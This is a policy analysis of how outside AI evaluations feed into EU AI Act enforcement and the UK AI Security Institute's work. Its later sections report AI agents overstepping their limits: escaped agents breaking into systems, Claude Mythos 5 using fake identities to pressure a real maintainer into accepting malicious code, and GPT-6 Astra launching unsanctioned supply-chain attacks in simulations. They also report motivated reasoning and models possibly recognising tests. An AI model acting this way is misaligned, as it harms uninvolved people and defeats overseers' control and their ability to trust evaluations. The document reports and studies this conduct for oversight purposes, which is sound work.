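Suppose someone at the AI Office reads the report on the intrusion case and takes it seriously. The developer has sold the model in the EU and signed the Code. Officials already have the developer's model report, in which the developer presumably repeats that the model cannot break into a network without human help.

The AI Office could begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal discussion with the developer. It could then send a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act for the developer's test records and anything else needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The developer is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it, and it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office can check the answer against the outside finding. If the developer replied that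 nobody had ever seen the model complete an attack, but the evaluator had already sent it results showing one, the false reply could itself bring a fine.

The AI Office can use Article 91 to demand data only from the company that provides the model. To get an evaluator's data, it would have to ask the evaluator to share it voluntarily or demand the company's copy.

If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's copy of Article 92, it can do so to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it collected was insufficient. It can also test the model to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which suggests that an alert helps but is not essential. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests if they meet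 the same independence standards as panel members. In the intrusion case, the experts would probably repeat the attack on a more realistic network, using the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Even a strong outside finding cannot replace that evaluation. The article also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but does not mention an evaluation for these measures. It would be odd if officials needed stronger evidence to order an extra safeguard than to take a model off the market, and in practice they would want solid evidence for a recall too, because the developer could challenge it in court as disproportionate.

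A developer can also offer commitments during the structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. This is quicker than a long dispute over fines, although outsiders may learn little about what went wrong.

The last step is a fine of up to 3% of the developer's yearly turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine: breaking the Act, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to the model and ignoring a corrective measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.

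An outside finding is probably most useful for proving negligence, because the developer had a clear warning. It would weaken a good-faith defence in California for the same reason.

The Commission is still writing some of the procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), published in October 2026, describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so an old audit could remain useful for a long time. Developers could see the case file only through outside advisers, such as lawyers, which may reassure evaluators who do not want the developer's engineers to read their methods.

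### Paid testers and confidential material

The Commission also pays outsiders to help it build tests. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The contractors' findings reach the AI Office more easily than anyone else's because officials have asked for them and have to decide whether to pay for them.

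The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His duties include helping with model testing, so he may be a good person for evaluators to approach with technical results.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, as well as the purpose of inspections and audits. According to the European Commission, developers send their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. The panel has its own secure interface for alerts and their supporting evidence (Springlex, 2025). The Commission also treats complaints as confidential.

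These rules protect an evaluator's unpublished methods as well as a company's secrets, but they also make it hard to find out what happened to a finding. EU law lets people request documents from the Commission, but officials can refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. An evaluator who wants a result to be public should therefore publish it separately, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

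### The first requests for information

The Commission introduced its enforcement team two days before the enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, put the team at 38 people, who supervise some of the richest companies in the world. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the research group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

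The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a founder of Prighter, a firm that represents model developers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", though he found them more complicated than the title suggests. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

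Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, received questions about safety and security. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, mainly because they had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests.

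According to Virkkunen, the requests went out in August, and the figure of 30 providers refers to copyright. She said the safety questions did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Later accounts sometimes blurred these details. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), for example, opened with requests to more than 30 providers, which the Commission confirmed at a press briefing on 1 September. The briefing may be why some people date the requests to September.

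The safety questions help outside evaluators. The Commission asked how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. A developer that had ignored the result in the intrusion case would now have to mention it or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. The questions fall well short of requiring the AI Office to respond to evaluators, but they give developers a reason to record what outsiders tell them.

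It is not publicly known whether the scientific panel has sent a qualified alert. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. In November, its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, discussed cooperation with the AI Board and with an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter mentions no alert, but Article 90 does not require the Commission to announce one. By early December, no formal proceedings, recall or fine under these rules had become public.

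### The escaped agents as a test case

The first real test of the new powers concerns last summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in, according to an earlier Euractiv headline.

The Commission took a harder line on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October, it had asked both companies for information about the attacks (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

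Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had first looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. Virkkunen again included "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked further questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

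On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so if the models were not yet on sale in the EU, the companies can argue that the Act did not apply.

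The Commission could answer that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached the real internet, but nobody had planned for that, so it is hard to call this real-world testing.

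The Commission's case would be strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. Article 55 would already have required the developer to assess that model's risks, and a later internal test would be a weak excuse for failing to do so. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked which versions were available in Europe. The companies' argument seems stronger for an unreleased research model, and a court may have to settle the question.

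Outside auditors have played little visible part in the case so far. The Commission learned about the break-ins from the companies, or at about the same time as everyone else. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to check those claims and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

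Auditors could have a larger role later. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered to fix its test environments, the Commission could make that commitment binding under Article 93. It would then need someone to check the fixes. In the case against X, it gave the job of checking to an independent auditor.

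## How findings can change EU rules and standards

If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over last summer's break-ins, it will be enforcing the AI Act as it stands. An evaluator who thinks the Act misses a danger needs the EU to change one of its texts, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Text | Who starts a change | Whom they consult | Must they consider evaluation evidence? | How long it takes |
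|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and criteria for systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | National experts | Thresholds must reflect the state of the art | Up to six months after adoption, plus drafting |
| Code of Practice | AI Office | Companies, academics, civil society, AI Board | No specific duty | About nine months for the first version |
| Commission guidelines | Commission | AI Board | No specific duty | No fixed time |
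| Harmonised standards | Commission requests them; European standards bodies write them | National standards bodies and interested groups | No specific duty | More than three years for the first one on AI |
| The AI Act itself | Commission, sometimes after a review | Member states, AI Board, public | Reviews must take relevant sources into account | About eight months for the 2026 amendment |

### Moving the 10²⁵ threshold

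Evaluators could find that some models trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations break into networks as often as the leading models do. Those models would have used less than a third of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The quickest response would be to designate the models one at a time. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include results on benchmarks and evaluations, so the finding would be directly relevant. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users and a model's access to tools. Parliament and Council have no vote on a designation. But someone would have to test each model, and the Commission would then have to make a separate case for it.

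Lowering the threshold would cover all such models at once. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to keep up with developments such as better algorithms (text on ai-act-law.eu). The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. The Commission could instead keep the 10²⁵ threshold and add a second one based on something other than computing power. Article 52 also allows it to update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

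Evaluators would have to show that a small model matches the most advanced models, because that is the Act's test. Showing that it is dangerous would not be enough. They would have to give the small and leading models the same tasks and tools. The Commission would also want to know how many models just below the threshold match the leaders. If only 4 of 40 did, designating those four would make more sense than lowering the threshold. With a lower threshold, the developers of the other 36 would have to contest the presumption, which they can do by demonstrating their models' capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

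If the evaluators published in January 2027, the AI Office might repeat the tests and have a draft ready by June. The Commission would consult national experts and normally take public comments for four weeks. If it adopted the act in September, Parliament and Council would have three months to object, and either could extend that period to six. The new threshold would then take effect between December 2027 and March 2028, or a little earlier if both said they would not object.

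The Commission could also do nothing. Another EU institution or a member state could then sue it for failing to act, as Sweden did when the Commission missed a legal deadline for criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The EU's General Court ruled for Sweden in 2015. However, the phrase "when necessary" gives the Commission much more discretion than a fixed deadline does. An evaluator would have almost no chance of bringing such a case itself.

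In practice, the pressure to change the threshold comes mostly from its age. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which was based on the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It did plan to review the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made the review a priority for the year and gave the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority.

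Regulators would have reason to raise the threshold if many ordinary models exceeded it and to lower it if dangerous models fell below it, and both can happen at once. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Adding a threshold based on test results would address both problems better than changing the number of operations, although developers might then try to keep their models' scores just below it.

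### Revising the Code and the guidelines

The AI Office can encourage a revision of the Code of Practice whenever it sees a need. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the Commission to assess whether the Code covers developers' duties and to publish the result. It also removes the Commission's power to formally approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU. A stricter Code would therefore remain voluntary, and companies that signed the current version could decline to sign it.

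Outside testers may have influenced the first version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The independent experts who wrote it published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and hundreds of participants commented, including researchers who test models. The final text requires outside evaluation in most cases, as many commenters wanted, but the drafters did not trace this requirement to any particular test result or submission.

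Evaluators now have a clearer opportunity. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office invited proposals on "embedded evaluation", the kind of long-term access that METR has at Anthropic. The Office asked who should qualify, what evaluators should be able to see, and when a company may redact or delay their reports. It will use the proposals to choose participants for an online workshop in January 2027, and will combine the submissions into one document that participants can comment on before the workshop. The Office has not promised to change the Code afterwards, but the people who will judge whether companies comply with the Code will have read the proposals.

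Officials can also change how they interpret the Code without rewriting it. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of one of the Code's commitments. That commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The study compares these requirements with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist. A similar study of the Code's rules on testing could use evaluators' findings to explain what counts as adequate tools or enough time.

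Commission guidelines are even easier to change, because Parliament and Council do not vote on them. The guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and the Commission could revise that number. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the guidelines were partly a response to companies' complaints about the Act's burden. Evaluators could press for changes in the same way. But guidelines only explain the law, and the EU's Court of Justice can disagree with them.

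### Who writes the technical standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Code of Practice does not give companies this presumption.

Work on the standards is far behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, in May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the evaluator in the intrusion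 case has no draft to comment on.

Anyone can comment on a draft standard for high-risk AI systems through a national standards body during a public consultation, which usually lasts about three months. But the standards committee's experts decide most of the wording long before then. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the AI committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Critics object that these companies are helping to write the tests they will have to pass.

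Defenders of the system reply that companies know how the technology works and that nobody could apply a standard written without them. National standards bodies, not companies, cast the final votes. EU law also requires the standards bodies to encourage consumer groups, trade unions and others to take part, and the EU pays for some of this participation. The Commission checks each standard before giving it legal effect, and a member state or Parliament can object.

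The point about expertise is valid, but these safeguards mostly apply late in the process. A committee meets for years, and a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a small evaluator may manage only a few. The Commission can reject a weak standard at the end, but most of the standards are already more than a year late, so it would be under pressure to accept it.

### The yearly review

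Article 112 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the European Commission to consider outside findings. Every year the Commission must assess whether to change the list of banned AI practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and border control. It must take into account the findings of EU institutions and "other relevant bodies or sources". The Commission decides which sources are relevant and does not have to reply to any of them.

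Article 112 also requires broader reviews. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and staff, review the whole Act by August 2029, and assess its enforcement by August 2031. The Commission can change the uses listed in Annex III by delegated act, but only Parliament and the Council can change the Act's bans.

The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), drew on three kinds of evidence. Most member states that took part saw no need for new bans, mainly because the existing ones were recent. A public consultation received 547 replies, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission also sorted 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of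 mostly wealthy countries, and examined about 30% of them in more detail.

The database relies mostly on news stories, and its summaries were often too short to show which rule applied. The Commission also set aside incidents that posed only hypothetical risks and had caused no harm. This criterion would probably exclude the intrusion case, in which the model attacked only a practice network. If later reviews use the same method, careful tests of what a model could do may count for less than news reports of small frauds.

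One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought existing EU laws seemed to cover the danger, but it marked the subject for further monitoring. An evaluator with evidence about hacking could use the next review to argue that those laws do not cover it.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The first review identified a possible gap that the EU has since closed with a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The older bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover these systems because they do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

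It is plausible, but not established, that a particular finding led to the ban. The Commission sent the review to the Council on 20 May. Parliament had already adopted its position on the Omnibus on 26 March, in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and negotiators had reached a deal on 7 May, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. Earlier versions of the analysis may have reached the negotiators, and outside research may also have influenced them. The Omnibus gives the widespread use of these systems as the reason for the ban and does not name a study.

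The ban gives future findings some legal weight. It covers even a system not designed to produce such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct "observed or reported misuse". If an evaluator shows a developer how to bypass the system's filters and the developer ignores the report, an authority could use that as evidence of a breach.

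Evaluators face a legal risk because testing for child abuse material may mean creating it. The Omnibus says the ban should not prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so evaluators should check that law before starting.

### Refused certificates

Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a notified body before they can be sold in the EU. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law. If it assesses a system and refuses to certify it, the refusal immediately bars the developer from selling that system in the EU.

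Few AI systems will need a certificate from a notified body. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need one. Developers of other Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, check their own systems. Developers of biometric systems can do the same if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, but must otherwise go to a notified body. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

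AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is assessed under the procedure for that product. The Omnibus makes clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself make an outside assessment compulsory. A manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. General-purpose models do not need certificates, so the model in the intrusion case could go on sale without one.

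A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons, and the developer can appeal. If the training data caused the failure, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body must also report the refusal to the national authority that supervises it and to other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a developer to keep applying to different bodies until one approves. But that authority may not be the one that polices products on the market, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the refusal.

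The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for these assessments when the Office supervises the system, for example when a company builds a facial recognition service on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The developer pays the notified body directly. Companies probably also pay their auditors under the White House Accord, but under the EU rules the Commission can withdraw the job from a notified body that does it badly.

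### Dates and duties after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most rules on high-risk AI would have started to apply. It delayed those rules by 16 months for uses listed in Annex III and by a year for regulated products.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not delay |
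| 2 December 2026 | The new bans; machine-readable marks on output from generative systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies already approved under certain product laws to apply for approval under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

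Missing standards were one reason for the delay. Member states were also slow to set up their authorities. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that only eight had named their contact points to the Commission by March 2026. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticised the Omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little might also dislike the delay, because the yearly reviews will have little experience of the high-risk rules to draw on before 2028.

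The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems in very large platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Assessments of AI in these platforms and search engines, which should include ChatGPT's search service, are to start from the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act. But officials may use information obtained under that act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. They can presumably read published audit reports, but a company could refuse to let them use the confidential parts.

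The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to respond to national authorities. An authority with good reason to suspect that one of these systems breaks the Act can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, or explain why not. An outside evaluator has no such right, but could take a finding about ChatGPT to the authority in Dublin or Berlin and try to persuade it to make a request. The procedure covers only AI systems, so even a national authority could not use it for a finding about the underlying model.

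## The British institute and the international network

Britain left the EU before the AI Act existed and has no similar law. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more about the leading American models than the American institute does, but no company has to act on AISI's findings.

### Legal status, access and money

Parliament has never defined AISI's tasks or powers in law, so a minister could change its mission or close it without a vote. AISI's website still lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the government has reorganised its departments.

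In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The missing measures include a legal power to demand access to a model, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks of companies' safety claims and a "power to stop". The EU's AI Office can already demand access, receive incident reports and take a model off the market.

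Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but the government then put off introducing a bill. A separate bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, never became law. It would have created an AI authority and required developers to let accredited auditors inspect them.

The government announced new measures on 12 October 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include planned changes to legislation, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Woollacott (2026) asked whether the pledges went far enough in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. When the committee reported five weeks after the announcement, the measures had not given AISI a right of access.

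AISI therefore relies on agreements with developers. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers have also let it read a model's full written reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot see.

The government funds AISI, so unlike many private auditors, it does not need fees from developers. It also pays outsiders. In 2024 it offered bounties for new tests, and in February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects under a £27 million fund for alignment research, to which several partners contribute. A researcher with a good testing method may have more success applying for a grant than complaining about a company.

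### What AISI publishes

AISI still publishes only some of its results, but these regularly include tests of named American models, which the American institute has mostly kept private since 2025. For example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its long simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

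A newer report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design went through a security review, and its designers planted no way in, unlike those of the network used in the Kimi K3 test. Both Astra models still broke in. AISI had disabled their safeguards, so the result is evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of what a customer could get them to do.

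Publishing results like these is a risk for an institute that depends on companies' consent. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

### The July incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff discovered that an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and help to write. The agent's task was to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, but it had targeted real people on the internet. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

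AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

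AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where the prompt was correct.

Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, so much of the response was voluntary. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. It also told GitHub, which hosts the project, and promised to limit internet access more tightly and monitor its tests live. OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. That review could make tests safer, but could also make it harder for evaluators to get the access they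 need.

The AI minister described this and the summer's other incidents to Parliament in a written statement on 7 September (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). Such an incident is difficult to fit into existing criminal law because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 mainly punishes people who knowingly enter or tamper with a computer without authority. Here an AI agent chose the targets without the knowledge of the people running the test.

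### GPT-6 Astra in simulations

AISI then built a safer way to look for the same behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's models in simulated hacking challenges. A second AI model simulated the network, the websites and the people, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer.

The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, because AISI's agents had been in that position in July. The instructions named the networks the model was allowed to attack. The most serious outcome was an attempt to get malicious code into an outside open-source project.

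In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

The researchers also studied the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to break the rules. When they added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

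The main weakness of the study is that GPT-6 Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and a model may attack more freely if it treats its targets as fake. Souly and colleagues accepted that this may explain some of the attacks, but argued that the model was breaking its instructions either way and sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The model's evidence of fakery could also be wrong, as when it miscounted the characters in a file's digital fingerprint and decided the fingerprint was fake.

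AISI had also switched off OpenAI's filters, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The 29.2% figure therefore measures how the model behaves in difficult hacking tasks without those filters, not how often the public version attacks anyone.

### What OpenAI and the government did about it

AISI ran these tests before the model's release, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), and OpenAI's published safety documentation included results from an early version. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by the model, with stricter isolation and closer monitoring inside the company. It is not clear whether AISI's results prompted any of these changes.

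OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, the opposite of what AISI found. Both could be right, because OpenAI was summarising its own set of tests while AISI looked at one serious kind of violation under difficult conditions. Unlike a regulator, AISI could not require OpenAI to explain the difference and could only publish its own numbers.

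The government's October measures came two weeks after AISI published the results, but the summer's incidents had already put ministers under pressure, so the timing is weak evidence of a link. The finding did not show a breach of British law, because no British law sets safety duties for developers of frontier models. The AI Office in Brussels could use the finding, since AISI has published it and OpenAI sells its models in the EU.

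AISI does not seem to have lost its access because of the critical report. For the December report, it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, with the safeguards off.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

In October AISI published a closer study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it questions about the maintainer.

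When asked about an attack with about four of these statements in its notes, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements in its notes. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only asked the model what it thought of the attack would have formed far too favourable a view of it.

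Mythos 5 often justified its attack by concluding, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. These errors all favoured continuing the attack, so the researchers called this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

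The researchers also ran the simulated challenges from the September study on eight models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they also raised the possibility that someone was testing them far more often. But Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising a test. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so it might have scored worse in longer tests.

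Anthropic cooperated closely with AISI. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full records of the incident, and Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe. AISI was investigating a failure in its own test, so it also agreed to give the records to METR for an independent review. METR is independent of AISI, but its staff work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, which makes it a less obvious choice for judging Anthropic's part.

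In November, the committee of MPs cited recent incidents with AI agents as a reason for public distrust. That was probably the clearest political effect of the summer's events, but it had not yet led to a new legal duty for Anthropic or anyone who runs such tests.

### When a developer fixes the problem

The best evidence that AISI can influence companies comes from September 2025, when OpenAI described how AISI had tested the company's safeguards against the use of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies, and the training of the software that detects dangerous requests. AISI published its own account of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic the same month.

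OpenAI had good reasons to fix its safeguards without legal pressure. It wanted them to work, AISI had shown it exactly how they failed, and the fixes did not require withdrawing a product. A company has less reason to cooperate when the remedy is to delay a release. Outsiders also had to rely largely on OpenAI and AISI for information about the fixes, and a company that ignored an evaluator's findings would have little reason to disclose it.

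### Joint testing with the United States

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models. They published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Their published joint test of 2026 was the July assessment of Kimi K3. They may still share results on American models privately.

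The institutes' separate results can serve as a rough check on each other. In 2026 AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4, which covered several subjects, was eight months. Although the estimates differ in scope, they are close enough that CAISI's instructions to promote American dominance probably did not distort its result much.

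### The international network

The American institute launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

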